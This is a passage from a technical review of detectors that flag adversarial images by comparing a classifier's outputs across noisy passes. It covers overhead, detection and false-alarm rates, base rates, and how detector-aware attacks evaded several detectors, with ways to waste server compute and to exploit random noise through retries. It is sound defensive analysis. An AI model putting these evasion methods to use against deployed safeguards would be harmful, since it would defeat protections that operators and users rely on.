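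*AdROD* (2026) reports a similar effect in systems that self-driving cars use to locate objects on the road, measuring overhead in multiples of one ordinary inference. A defence based on JPEG compression had an overhead of 6.7, mostly because the compression ran on the CPU. ObjectSeeker, which repeats the detection with different parts of the image masked, had an overhead of 96.6. One version of AdROD's defence uses several models but can switch them off, which reduced its average overhead to 5.08, at 13.9 frames a second.

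Model mutation testing can take hundreds of passes to determine that an image is benign, so it requires much more computation than any of the designs that use a handful.

### Detectors that need only one pass

Some detectors look for signs of attack in the intermediate values a network computes on the way to its answer, instead of running the model again. One such detector uses the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those typical of each class, allowing for how much the features normally vary. Kalita and Singh tested this score on the same attacked images as their consistency score. The AUROC for PGD attacks was as follows.

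| Score | Passes | PGD 2/255 | PGD 4/255 | PGD 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 1 | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Consistency | 7 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Feature movement | 7 | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The six extra passes clearly improved detection only against the weaker attacks. Against the strongest, the single-pass score did better than the consistency score and nearly as well as the feature-movement score.

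In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) observe that an attack often causes an unusually large change at just a few of a network's layers. They train small networks on benign images to reconstruct the values at earlier layers from those at the last one. If the reconstruction fails badly, especially at only a few layers, the detector flags the input as suspicious. Computing this reconstruction score, called Recovery Testing, requires only the reference pass and the small networks.

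The full detector adds a second score, computed by running the model again on one to six slightly transformed versions of the image, so it needs more than one pass. The extra passes help against some attacks. On CIFAR-10, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.960 against the Square attack, which searches at random without using gradients, compared with 0.854 for Recovery Testing alone. For the second score, one transformed version worked about as well as four, so two passes in total may be enough.

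Yun and colleagues also measured the size of the added networks. For ResNet-110, these networks have 2.6 million parameters, about 1.5 times as many as the classifier. BEYOND, another detector that relies on a large external model, adds nearly 12 times the classifier's parameter count. A single-pass detector may therefore save running time but use more memory, and its extra networks need retraining for each new classifier.

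Reading the internal values can also be slow. *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020), a detector designed together with its own hardware, records which neurons contribute most to the answer and compares them with the usual pattern for the predicted class. Sorting through all the intermediate values in software took 15.4 times as long as ordinary inference on AlexNet and 50.7 times as long on ResNet50. With special hardware and a simpler rule for choosing neurons, the fastest version added 2.1% to the running time on AlexNet but took 2.1 times as long as ordinary inference on ResNet18. The hardware made the chip 5.2% larger.

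That version is fast because it analyses one layer while the model computes the next. This overlap reduces the delay but not the amount of computation, and Gan and colleagues note that it saves little energy. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) reports an added delay of 28.5%, but this figure also leaves out computation, because the detector runs additional models in parallel with the classifier.

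### Inputs designed to waste computing time

With early stopping, some inputs need more passes than others, and an attacker can exploit this by sending inputs that stay in the undecided band. Samavatian and colleagues don't test this, but the risk follows from the loop. Any image will work if its output distance keeps the average between the two inner thresholds, even if it doesn't fool the classifier, and some ordinary images already have such distances. To find these images, an attacker could submit many, time the responses and keep the slowest.

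Suppose a server can run 1,000 full passes a second. With M = 4 and an average of 2.4 passes per input, it can handle about 417 normal inputs a second. If an attacker sends 100 inputs a second that each use the maximum of five passes, they take up 500 passes and leave room for 208 normal inputs. With M = 8, the server can handle 357 normal inputs a second without an attack, but the attacker's 100 inputs use nine passes each and leave room for only 36. If those 100 had been normal inputs, there would still have been room for 257 others.

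Random noise makes the attack less efficient because it pushes many inputs out of the band. The earlier example input, whose typical distance is halfway between the inner thresholds, would need an average of about 2.8 perturbed passes with M = 4 and 4.1 with M = 8, well short of the limit. The attacker would do better with images whose distance varies little from pass to pass.

The pass limit caps how many passes each input can take, though it can't prevent this attack. Without a limit, a single input could take thousands of passes, as in the mutation test. With M = 4, no input can take more than 5 passes, so an operator preparing for the worst case needs about 2.1 times the capacity that normal traffic requires. With M = 8, the figure is 3.2 times. Most of the improvement in detection came from the first one to three perturbed passes, so a low limit sacrifices little accuracy.

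An operator could also lower the limit only when the server is busy, but this would create a new weakness. HASI and DNNShield accept inputs that are still undecided at the limit, so an attacker could flood the server and then send adversarial images while the limit is low. Counting passes instead of requests toward each user's allowance avoids this problem, because slow inputs then use up the attacker's own allowance. Detectors with a fixed number of passes, such as feature squeezing and Falcon, have no undecided band to exploit, but they run all their passes on every input.

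## How often the detectors are right and wrong

Extra passes are worth the added computation only if the detector catches most attacks without flagging many benign inputs. The attacks in this section target only the classifier, so the results are closer to a best case than to how the detector would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

### DNNShield and HASI

Samavatian and colleagues tested DNNShield on ImageNet photographs with 14 variants of the Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net attacks. Half targeted the next most likely class and half the least likely. For comparison, they also tested feature squeezing, refitted to their images, and an inexact-multiplier defence, used as a detector that compares labels.

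| Detector | VGG16: detection | VGG16: false positives | ResNet50: detection | ResNet50: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNNShield | 86% | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| Feature squeezing | 55% | 6% | 79% | 3% |
| Inexact multiplier | 36% | 29% | 15% | 19% |

For HASI, Samavatian and colleagues report the same detection rate as for DNNShield on every one of the 14 variants.

The averages in the table are lower than a plain average over the 14 variants, which is 90% on VGG16 and 94% on ResNet50 for DNNShield, and 67% and 86% for feature squeezing. It's unclear how the team weighted the attacks. DNNShield leads by either measure, but its lead on VGG16 is 31 points in the table and 23 with the plain average.

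That lead comes entirely from four high-confidence variants, which used a confidence setting k of 70 on VGG16 and 140 on ResNet50. The next table gives plain averages for those four and for the other ten.

| Attacks | DNNShield, VGG16 | Feature squeezing, VGG16 | DNNShield, ResNet50 | Feature squeezing, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four high-confidence variants | 88% | 6% | 90% | 61% |
| Other ten variants | 91% | 91% | 96% | 97% |

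The largest differences were on VGG16. DNNShield caught 78% of the images from one high-confidence elastic-net attack aimed at the next most likely class, while feature squeezing caught 4%. Feature squeezing did as well as DNNShield against the other ten variants, and it raised half as many false alarms on ResNet50.

Feature squeezing did better than DNNShield against one sparse attack, the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner. When this attack targeted the next most likely class on VGG16, feature squeezing caught every image and DNNShield caught 67%. Feature squeezing's median filter probably explains its result, as the filter also worked well against L0 attacks on CIFAR-10. Sparse changes alone can't explain DNNShield's misses, because it caught every L0 image that targeted the least likely class.

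The choice of target mattered for the other attacks too. On VGG16, DNNShield's detection rate was always lower when the attack aimed for the next most likely class, with a plain average of 82% across those seven variants. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer can choose the easier target, so 82% may be a better estimate than 86% of the detection rate such an attacker would face.

Sample size also limits the precision of these figures. If the samples were as large as those in the noise measurements on VGG16 (1,000 benign images and about 100 per attack), the margin of error would be about 1.5 points for a false positive rate of 6% and about 8 points for a detection rate of 78%.

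### Falcon

Shen and colleagues tested Falcon on larger samples of 10,000 to 20,000 test images per dataset. The datasets were CIFAR-10, ImageNet, ImageNet-10 (ten classes picked at random from ImageNet) and CelebA (photographs of 100 celebrities' faces). All ten attacks were untargeted, and they included PGD, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack and two that add the same pattern to every image.

The table shows the lowest and highest detection rates across the ten attacks on ResNet50. BEYOND was generally the strongest of the seven rival detectors. The Gaussian-noise detector flags any change of label, so it has no threshold to adjust. Its false positive rate is in brackets in the last column. The other three detectors had a false positive rate of 5%.

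| Dataset | Falcon | BEYOND | Feature squeezing | Gaussian-noise detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85–94% | 74–90% | 5–46% | 67–82% (12%) |
| ImageNet-10 | 94–99% | 85–91% | 24–86% | 71–79% (10%) |
| ImageNet | 89–94% | 68–81% | 17–65% | 52–64% (10%) |
| CelebA | 89–98% | 64–73% | 40–52% | 60–70% (24%) |

Falcon's score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two passes' confidence scores, plus 1 if the label changes. The similarity is 1 when the confidence scores keep the same proportions and 0 when the two passes assign confidence to entirely different classes. Shen and colleagues propose a fixed threshold of 0.5, but for the comparison they set the false positive rate to 5% on each dataset.

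The published figures for this score are slightly inconsistent. Using labels alone, Falcon caught 87.3% of images from the DSA attack on ImageNet, with 5.28% false positives. Using the full score, it caught 90.0%, with 5.00% false positives. An image scores at least 1 if its label changes and at most 1 if it doesn't. To catch more than 87.3%, the full score needs a threshold low enough to catch some attack images whose labels don't change. That threshold would also flag every clean image whose label does change, so the false positive rate should be at least 5.28%. The two results therefore can't both describe the same images and noise, though the discrepancy is too small to affect Falcon's lead over the other detectors.

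Falcon's detection rate depends more on its training data. When Shen and colleagues trained it on ten ImageNet classes and tested it on all 1,000, it caught 81% to 85% of attacks on ResNet50 at a 5% false positive rate. A version trained on CIFAR-10 caught only 59% of AutoAttack images on ImageNet. That version caught just 6% of attacks on CelebA, a dataset of faces, and a version trained on CelebA caught 7% on ImageNet. Flagging images at random would catch 5%.

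Shen and colleagues also tested Falcon on image-recognition services from Baidu, Tencent, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Google. They used four attacks that don't need access to the model's internals, starting from 100 clean photographs of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They report about 80% detection at 5% false positives, though the individual detection rates range from 78% to 96% and average 87%. Feature squeezing caught 6% to 48% at the same false positive rate. The Gaussian-noise detector caught 59% to 76%, but flagged 11% to 15% of clean images.

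A 5% false positive rate on 100 clean photographs means five false alarms. That result is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, so the test shows that Falcon works on commercial services but gives little information about how many false alarms a customer would see.

### Medical scans and WiFi signals

The radiology study, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, runs eight noisy passes on each scan and takes the median change in the prediction. The detection threshold is twice the standard deviation of the changes for clean scans.

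The averages given earlier, 94.8% detection and 3.0% false positives, cover chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, with three networks and four attacks. The weakest result was 81.7% detection with 4.6% false positives, for a single-step attack on retinal photographs. The chest X-ray test set had 624 images and the retinal one had 640.

These averages exclude failed attacks and scans that the network misclassified before any attack. The attacks stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, so even the PGD images were just across the decision boundary, where they are easiest to detect.

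In a separate test on all 624 chest X-rays, detection fell to 86.1%, while false positives stayed at 3.0%. The study gives cumulative results for scans grouped by how close the network's output, a number between 0 and 1, was to the correct answer. Subtracting each group from the next gives the rates below, if the same threshold applied throughout.

| Distance from the correct answer before the attack | Scans | Attacked versions flagged | Clean versions flagged |
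|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.2 | 429 | 98% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 128 | 80% | 7.0% |
| Over 0.5 (already misclassified) | 67 | 22% | 2.4% |

About 52 of the 87 misses were on misclassified scans. An attacker has little reason to alter a scan that the network already gets wrong, so many of these may not have been real attacks. The middle row is more worrying because the network classified those scans correctly, but the detector did worse on them in both respects.

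WiFi sensing infers movement from the way people and objects disturb radio signals. In June 2026, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues presented NoiFi, a detector for such systems, in *Noise, Why Can’t You Bend?* NoiFi also compares passes, but it uses only the noise in the input. A denoising network estimates the clean signal, and NoiFi subtracts this estimate from the input to get the noise. It then runs the classifier on the noise and on five copies with their values shuffled. Shuffling destroys any pattern an attacker has built into the noise, so the features should change a lot if the noise is adversarial and only a little if it is ordinary.

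Shahriar and colleagues tested NoiFi on 100 perturbations per attack, using two datasets of human activities and a robot arm's movements respectively. They set the threshold for a false positive rate below 1%. NoiFi caught at least 84% of the perturbations in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset, attack and attacker's access to the model. It caught 45% in the other two, which were both single-step attacks on the human-activity data.

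The benign examples made this test easier than real use would be. Shahriar and colleagues created them by shuffling the attackers' noise, which is also how NoiFi makes its comparison copies. Performance fell only slightly with more realistic disturbances. Against one attack, the AUROC was 1.000 with shuffled noise, 0.986 with isolated spikes and 0.979 with short bursts. But if there were only 100 benign examples, a false positive rate below 1% means there were no false alarms, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

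### When attacks are rare

Most alarms are false when attacks are rare, as an earlier example with a made-up detector showed. DNNShield's rates on ResNet50, 88% detection and 6% false positives, lead to the same problem if one input in 1,000 is adversarial. A million inputs contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 benign inputs. The detector raises

$$0.88 \times 1{,}000 = 880 \text{ true alarms}, \qquad 0.06 \times 999{,}000 = 59{,}940 \text{ false alarms}$$

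Only 880 of the 60,820 alarms are real, or about 1.4%. In general, if a share π of inputs is adversarial, D is the detection rate and F the false positive rate, the odds that an alarm is real are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{D}{F}$$

An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by D/F, which is about 15 here, raising them from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 68. About 13% of alarms would be real if one input in 100 were adversarial, and 62% if one in ten were.

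Even if the detector caught every attack, only 1.6% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real at an 88% detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 6% to about 0.09%.

If a detector has a 6% chance of flagging each benign input, independently of the others, a harmless user who submits 50 images has a 95% chance of setting off at least one alarm. An operator who blocked users after their first alarm would therefore block almost every regular user.

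The detector can still be useful when most alarms are false. Of the 939,180 inputs it accepts, 120 are adversarial, or about one in 7,800, compared with one in 1,000 among all inputs. Whether that is worth 59,940 false alarms depends on how much work each alarm creates, which is little if someone only has to ask for a second photograph and more if a doctor has to check the scan.

Few studies measure detectors at very low false positive rates. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) aimed for a rate of 0.1% and checked it on 100,000 benign ImageNet photographs. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and allowed attacks to change each pixel by up to 3/255. Their detector needs only one pass, but they compared it with several that use more. One of these, from *TTP* (2025), adds a border to the image and compares CLIP's features before and after.

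The table applies published rates to a million inputs, 1,000 of them adversarial. The rates for the three detectors on CLIP are for PGD attacks with 40 steps.

| Detector | Detection | False positives | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNNShield, ResNet50 | 88% | 6% | 880 | 59,940 | 1.4% |
| Radiology detector, average | 94.8% | 3.0% | 948 | 29,970 | 3.1% |
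| Feature squeezing, CLIP | 21.5% | 0.079% | 215 | 789 | 21% |
| TTP, CLIP | 95.6% | 0.089% | 956 | 889 | 52% |
| VoteAlign, CLIP | 99.97% | 0.027% | 1,000 | 270 | 79% |

Feature squeezing misses nearly four fifths of the attacks, but its alarms are about 15 times as likely to be real as DNNShield's. TTP compares two passes and still has few false alarms, but its detection rate was less stable and fell to 59% against a PGD variant with a different objective. VoteAlign caught at least 99.5% of attacks in all five settings. However, Wan and Yang trained it on 8,000 pairs of clean and PGD-attacked images, and four of the five settings were versions of PGD, so this result is weak evidence of how it would handle very different attacks.

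At such low rates, a few unusual benign images determine the threshold. Wan and Yang set theirs using 50,000 images, of which only about 50 could score above it. They point out that a detector can separate most clean and attacked images well and still fail at this threshold. In the WiFi tests, for example, an older detector called NoiSec had a higher AUROC than NoiFi (0.984 against 0.960) when an attacker with full access to the model used the single-step attack on human activity recognition. But with false positives below 1%, NoiSec caught only 29% of these attacks, while NoiFi caught 45%.

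Confirming a very low false positive rate also takes many images. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a team would need to test about 3,000 benign images and get no false alarms. A sample of 1,000 would be too small even if it produced none.

### Which benign inputs cause false alarms

Benign images that the model classifies with low confidence are prone to false alarms, so DNNShield gives them weaker noise. The radiology detector uses the same noise for every scan. It flagged 7.0% of the clean X-rays in the middle confidence group, about four times the rate for the most confident group.

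In the mutation tests, unaltered images that the network misclassified changed label far more often than those it classified correctly. Yet the radiology detector flagged only 2.4% of misclassified X-rays. That figure is uncertain because it represents fewer than two scans on average, but a wrong prediction can remain stable under perturbation. When a detector flags a misclassified image that nobody attacked, it counts as a false alarm, but it may still prevent an error.

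Poor image quality can also set off a detector, as with the darkened and dirty images in the HAWKEYE tests. Noise is a particular problem because the detector adds more of it. The classifier may already be close to failing on a grainy image, and the noise added in the perturbed pass can make it fail.

Images from a new source may also cause false positives, but the detectors that compare passes rarely flagged them in Wan and Yang's tests. The team set thresholds on ImageNet for a 0.5% false positive rate, then tested 2,000 benign images each of food, textures and satellite views. Four detectors that compare an image with altered copies flagged at most 0.65% of each set. Three single-pass detectors that look for unusual internal features flagged 33% to 57% of the satellite images. Comparing an image with altered copies may help because it gives each image its own baseline.

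A detector can have a low false positive rate on new images because its threshold is too high for them, which also makes it miss attacks. Defend-CLIP, one of the four, compares how far the features move at different noise levels. With the threshold set on ImageNet, it flagged no benign food pictures but caught only 35% of attacks on them. Setting the threshold on food pictures raised detection to 89%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

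### Why results from different papers can't be ranked

Feature squeezing shows how much results depend on the test. All five rows below are for ImageNet.

| Study | Model | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2017 | Their ImageNet classifier | 86% | 8.3% |
| Samavatian and colleagues, 2022 | VGG16 | 55% | 6% |
| Samavatian and colleagues, 2022 | ResNet50 | 79% | 3% |
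| Shen and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet50 | 17–65% | 5% |
| Wan and Yang, 2026 | CLIP | 21–37% | 0.08% |

The two ResNet50 rows differ widely even though the model and dataset have the same names. Samavatian and colleagues used targeted attacks and refitted the detector to their images, while Shen and colleagues used untargeted attacks and left the detector at its default settings. Because of these differences, DNNShield's 88% can't be compared directly with Falcon's 89% to 94%.

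Attacks with the same name can differ in strength. The radiology study stopped PGD at the boundary, while Wan and Yang ran it for 40 steps. Changing only the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced feature squeezing's detection rate on VGG16 from 84% to 6%.

Studies also differ in which inputs they count as adversarial. Wan and Yang count an attack only if it changes a correct label to a wrong one. Shahriar and colleagues include perturbed inputs that failed to fool the classifier. When the attacker had full access to the model, these made up more than a quarter of the inputs from the single-step attack on human activity data. In their mutation tests, Wang and colleagues group unaltered images that the model misclassified with adversarial ones, while other studies leave such images out or treat them as benign. A detector that flagged every such image would score better in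 Wang and colleagues' tests than in studies that treat them as benign.

Testing the detectors on the same model, images and attacks removes most of these differences, but someone still has to choose each detector's settings. Designers have usually had time to tune their own detector, while a rival run on its default settings can be at a disadvantage if those settings suit a different dataset.

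## Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows about the detector wants the classifier to give a wrong answer that stays the same when the detector adds noise. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that every proposed defence should be tested against an attack designed after the defence is complete, using all available knowledge of it. Most evaluators assume that the attacker knows the whole design, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the design leaks.

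### Two aims that may conflict

A classifier usually labels an ordinary photograph correctly and keeps that label when noise is added. To change the label, the attacker has to move the photograph across a decision boundary, and just past the boundary even weak noise may change the label back. To make the wrong label stable, the attacker has to move the photograph further, which takes more distortion.

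The attacker's two aims, a wrong classification and a stable prediction, don't always conflict. Replacing a cat picture with a real photograph of a dog would achieve both, because the classifier's "dog" prediction would be stable. But the attacker has to stay close to the original image, so the attack works only if a stable, wrongly classified image exists within that distance and the attacker's search can find it.

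In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh measured this conflict by running 20 steps of PGD against four CIFAR-10 networks. The attack's objective rewarded classifier error and penalized instability under the detector's six mild changes, with a weight λ on the penalty. The attacker knew what the changes were but not which random noise the defender would draw.

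| Limit per pixel | Weight λ | Attacks that fooled the classifier | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

Kalita and Singh conclude that, with this objective, the attacker can fool the model or stay stable, but rarely both. That conclusion fits the heavy weight better than the moderate one. If the scores of clean and attacked images were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.67 would catch only about 15% of attacked images at a 5% false positive rate. Since 86% of the attacks at 8/255 fooled the classifier, well over half of all attempts would then produce a wrong answer that the detector misses.

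The AUROC of 0.05 is harder to interpret, because it compares clean images with all attacked images, and 91% of the attacks had failed to change the label. The search had mostly made correctly classified images even more stable. The few successful attacks, about 9% of the attacked images, were still hard to detect. Their own AUROC can't have been much above 0.05/0.09, or 0.56, even if every failed attack scored as less suspicious than every clean image.

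The low success rate may also be due more to the search than to a lack of stable misclassified images. The original image is stable, and moving it towards the boundary makes it less so. A heavy penalty can therefore keep the search on the original side, even if there are stable images further into the wrong region. Kalita and Singh tested only this objective. They say stronger attacks may break the trade-off, and they don't claim the detector is robust.

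### Attacks that achieved both aims

Two earlier evaluations found images that fooled both the classifier and the detector. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) attacked an early version of feature squeezing that had one colour filter and one median filter. The attack started from up to 100 correctly classified test images per dataset and succeeded on all of them. The table gives the average L2 distortion needed to beat each filter alone and the full detector.

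| What the attack had to beat | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Classifier after the colour filter | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Classifier after the median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Classifier and full detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

To evade the detector, the attacker had to distort the images about three times as much, but He and colleagues still judged the changes small. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had an average L1 score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals, so the filters disturbed the attacked images less.

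A better search might need less distortion than this attack did. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed more distortion to beat the colour filter alone (0.945) than to beat the full detector (0.601), even though an image that beats the full detector will generally stay misclassified after the colour filter too.

The MNIST result also depends on the threshold. He et al. used a threshold of 0.3076, and their adversarial images scored 0.209 on average. The later version of feature squeezing used 0.0029 for MNIST, which would catch such images unless the attacker aimed for a lower score. When Xu et al. attacked their own detector on MNIST, they succeeded at most 68% of the time.

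The other evaluation concerned a statistical test by Roth and colleagues, which averages the logits over many copies of an image with random noise added and checks whether another class gains on the predicted one by more than normal. They reported that it detected 99% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with under 1% false positives. They also suggested that an attacker who knows about the detector might look for changes that work on average across the noise.

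Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, tested that attack and one of their own, which made the logits resemble those of typical benign images in the target class, both with and without noise. They ran both attacks against Roth and colleagues' statistical test and against a small neural network trained to detect attacks from the same logits. Every attack changed each pixel by at most 8/255 and fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false positive rate. Noise levels are standard deviations for pixel values from −1 to 1.

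| Detector | Noise level | Unaware attack | Averaged over noise | Imitating benign logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| Statistical test | 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Trained detector | 0.1 | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Trained detector | 1 | 99.7% | 81.6% | 0.2% |

A detection rate below 5% means the attacked images set off fewer alarms than benign ones. The attacker achieved this within the same pixel limit as the unaware attack, so for this detector, evading detection hardly conflicted with fooling the classifier. A single detector-aware test can also be misleading, since someone who tried only the noise-averaged attack would have concluded that the trained detector was fairly secure.

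Hosseini and colleagues then retrained their detector on the imitating images. It caught 62.7% of new imitating images, but only 1.7% once the attacker optimized against the retrained detector as well. After 25 rounds of attacking and retraining, it caught 83.1% of the original imitating images and 2.9% of images made to evade it. They conclude that logits can't be used to detect adversarial inputs, which is a broad claim to base on one network and one dataset.

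In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) weakened all thirteen published defences they examined, although the designers of nearly all of them had run detector-aware or similar tests. The thirteen included Roth and colleagues' statistical test and the detector from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, both of which compare outputs before and after adding noise. According to an earlier diagnosis repeated in *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the statistical test rests on the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial inputs will work for all of them.

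According to Tramèr and colleagues, many evaluations fail because the attack optimises an objective that doesn't match success well. Even a perfect search would then return images that the defence catches, and the defence would look secure only because the objective was wrong.

### Why DNNShield's own test is weak evidence

DNNShield's detector-aware test has this problem. Samavatian and colleagues looked for an image that the classifier would get wrong, that stayed close to the original, and whose output probabilities matched those of a randomly chosen benign image from the target class. A weight β set how much the match counted. The last column below is the share of attacks that fooled the classifier multiplied by the share of those successful attacks that the detector missed.

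| Network | β | Fooled the classifier | L2 distortion | Detected | Fooled both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.001 | 100% | 2.48 | 99% | 1% |
| VGG16 | 0.01 | 100% | 10.14 | 95% | 5% |
| VGG16 | 0.1 | 58% | 41.58 | 81% | 11% |
| ResNet50 | 0.001 | 100% | 1.42 | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet50 | 0.01 | 100% | 8.45 | 84% | 16% |
| ResNet50 | 0.1 | 31% | 46.99 | 39% | 19% |

Samavatian and colleagues conclude that DNNShield is robust to attacks that aim for a low L1 distance. When attacks gave this goal the highest weight, many failed to fool even the unprotected classifier. Compared with the next-highest weight, distortion was 4.1 times as high on VGG16 and 5.6 times as high on ResNet50, enough to leave clearly visible marks.

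An attacker targeting ResNet50 has little reason to use the highest weight, though. At β = 0.01, 16% of attacks fooled both the classifier and the detector, with a distortion of 9.22, compared with 11.56 for the ordinary high-confidence Carlini-Wagner images in the same study. Raising β to 0.1 increased the success rate by only three percentage points.

An attacker could also try every weight on each image and keep whichever worked. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring a defence this way, by the best attack on each image. On ResNet50, between 19% and 35% of the images would then have fooled both the classifier and the detector, depending on how much the successes at different weights overlapped. Choosing the benign image to copy at random probably weakened the attack too, since Samavatian and colleagues report that a few of these images led to much less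 distortion than the average.

The more serious problem is that the attacker's objective was to match a benign image's noise-free output, and it did not include the response to dropped weights. DNNShield runs extra passes because two images with the same noise-free output can respond differently when weights are dropped. A Carlini-Wagner image with almost 100% confidence already has nearly the same probabilities as a confident benign image, and DNNShield catches most such images. Matching the probabilities more closely gives the attacker little control over the perturbed pass.

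Samavatian and colleagues borrowed Tramèr and colleagues' idea of copying a benign image. The original version matches the values at one of the network's inner layers. Those values hold much more information about how the network processes the image than the final probabilities do, so matching them is more likely to reproduce the benign image's response to noise.

Samavatian and colleagues also tried including noise in the search. With noise scaled to confidence, as in DNNShield, the attack didn't converge on a successful image. The attack also failed with noise of a fixed strength, which they attribute to DNNShield adjusting its noise to each input.

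This failure is weak evidence of security. Their other attacks show that misclassified images are easy to find on both networks, so a search that finds none may be working badly. Random noise makes the direction of each step unreliable, and averaging more draws per step or taking smaller steps might have fixed that. Even if a noise-averaged attack had converged and been caught, that wouldn't have shown the detector was secure, because Hosseini and colleagues' trained detector caught most noise-averaged attacks but almost none that imitated benign logits.

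### Falcon's three tests

Shen and colleagues tested Falcon against three kinds of detector-aware attack. The first changed only the regions that the classifier relies on, which Falcon's noise is meant to spare. The second added evading the detector to the attacker's goal of fooling the classifier. The third, Orthogonal-PGD, is a standard attack for evaluating detectors and is designed to keep progress on either goal from undoing progress on the other. The table gives detection rates on ImageNet with ResNet50 at a 5% false positive rate.

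| Base attack | Unaware | Important regions only | Detector in the objective | Orthogonal-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 90.0% | 88.5% | 82.4% | – |
| PGD | 93.1% | 92.5% | 60.5% | 64.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 94.0% | 92.8% | 63.8% | – |

Confining the changes to important regions barely affected detection, but it also restricts the attacker, so it's the least demanding of the three tests. The other two attacks had a large effect on PGD and Carlini-Wagner images. When PGD included the detector in its objective, the share of images that Falcon missed rose from 6.9% to 39.5%. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that Falcon can maintain its accuracy against an attacker with complete knowledge. The paper's text also gives detection rates of over 64% for these attacks, but the lowest rate in its table is 60.5%.

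When Shen and colleagues trained Falcon on only ten of the 1,000 classes, the lowest detection rate was 51.7%, the basis for their claim of over 50%. This is still far better than feature squeezing, which caught 0.1% of Orthogonal-PGD images.

Two other results suggest that a stronger attack would do more damage. The Gaussian-noise detector caught 58.1% of Orthogonal-PGD images, compared with 58.2% of the PGD images made without knowledge of the detector on ImageNet, so Orthogonal-PGD had probably not adapted to it. Hosseini and colleagues had also shown that a noise-based detector can fail almost completely against an attack that adapts to it.

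Shen and colleagues also raised the pixel limit from 8/255 to 75/255, close to 30% of the full range. Falcon's AUROC fell only from 0.914 to 0.875 when the attack's objective included the detector, and Orthogonal-PGD gave similar figures. With no limit, an attacker could submit a real photograph of another class, and Falcon would accept it about 95% of the time. Detection should therefore fall steeply as the limit rises. It hardly fell, so the attacks probably made poor use of the higher limit.

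A 52% detection rate also gives less protection than it would with a random detector, because Falcon's noise is deterministic. An attacker with copies of the detector and classifier could find an image that always passes in about two private attempts, and the operator would never see the failures.

### What fresh noise gives the defender

If the detector uses random noise, even an attacker who has a copy of it risks setting off an alarm with every submission. This risk matters if the operator acts on alarms.

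Fresh noise doesn't hide how the detector behaves on average, and the attack that defeated the statistical test needed only that average. An attacker who fails also has a reason to try again, because the noise will be different. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that defences against attackers with full knowledge should avoid randomness where possible, because it can make a deployed defence less secure than a deterministic version. They add that deterministic defences are easier to evaluate, and that removing the randomness doesn't weaken a truly robust defence.

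Suppose that a detector catches each try 88% of the time, which is DNNShield's average on ResNet50 against unaware attacks, and that the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of five tries gets through is

$$1 - 0.88^5 \approx 0.47$$

After ten tries it would be 72%, and after twenty, 92%.

Real tries are not independent, because the 88% is an average over images that differ in how easy they are to catch. At one extreme, the detector always catches 88% of the images and never catches the rest, so resubmitting an image doesn't help and the chance of getting through stays at 12%. If it instead catches half of the images 98% of the time and the other half 78% of the time, five submissions of one randomly chosen image have a 40% chance of at least one getting through. For repeated submissions of one such image with fresh noise, differences between images can only lower the chance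 from 47%.

An attacker who can simulate the detector could search for an image that it catches only half the time, rather than choosing one at random. Submitting that image five times would give a 97% chance of at least one success. An attacker without a copy of the detector can still use each rejection to adjust the next image. The 47% figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum.

Attackers also gain less from resubmitting an image when the detector averages many passes, because its verdict is nearly the same each time. HASI and DNNShield decide most inputs after one perturbed pass, so those verdicts depend on a single draw of noise, and borderline images are more likely to get a different result when resubmitted. An operator could store each verdict and return it whenever the same image comes back, but this only works for exact copies.

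### Limits on retries

The operator can also limit how many tries an attacker gets. If the operator blocked users after their first alarm, an attacker who is caught 88% of the time would have a 12% chance of success. But with a 6% false positive rate, this would also block most regular users eventually.

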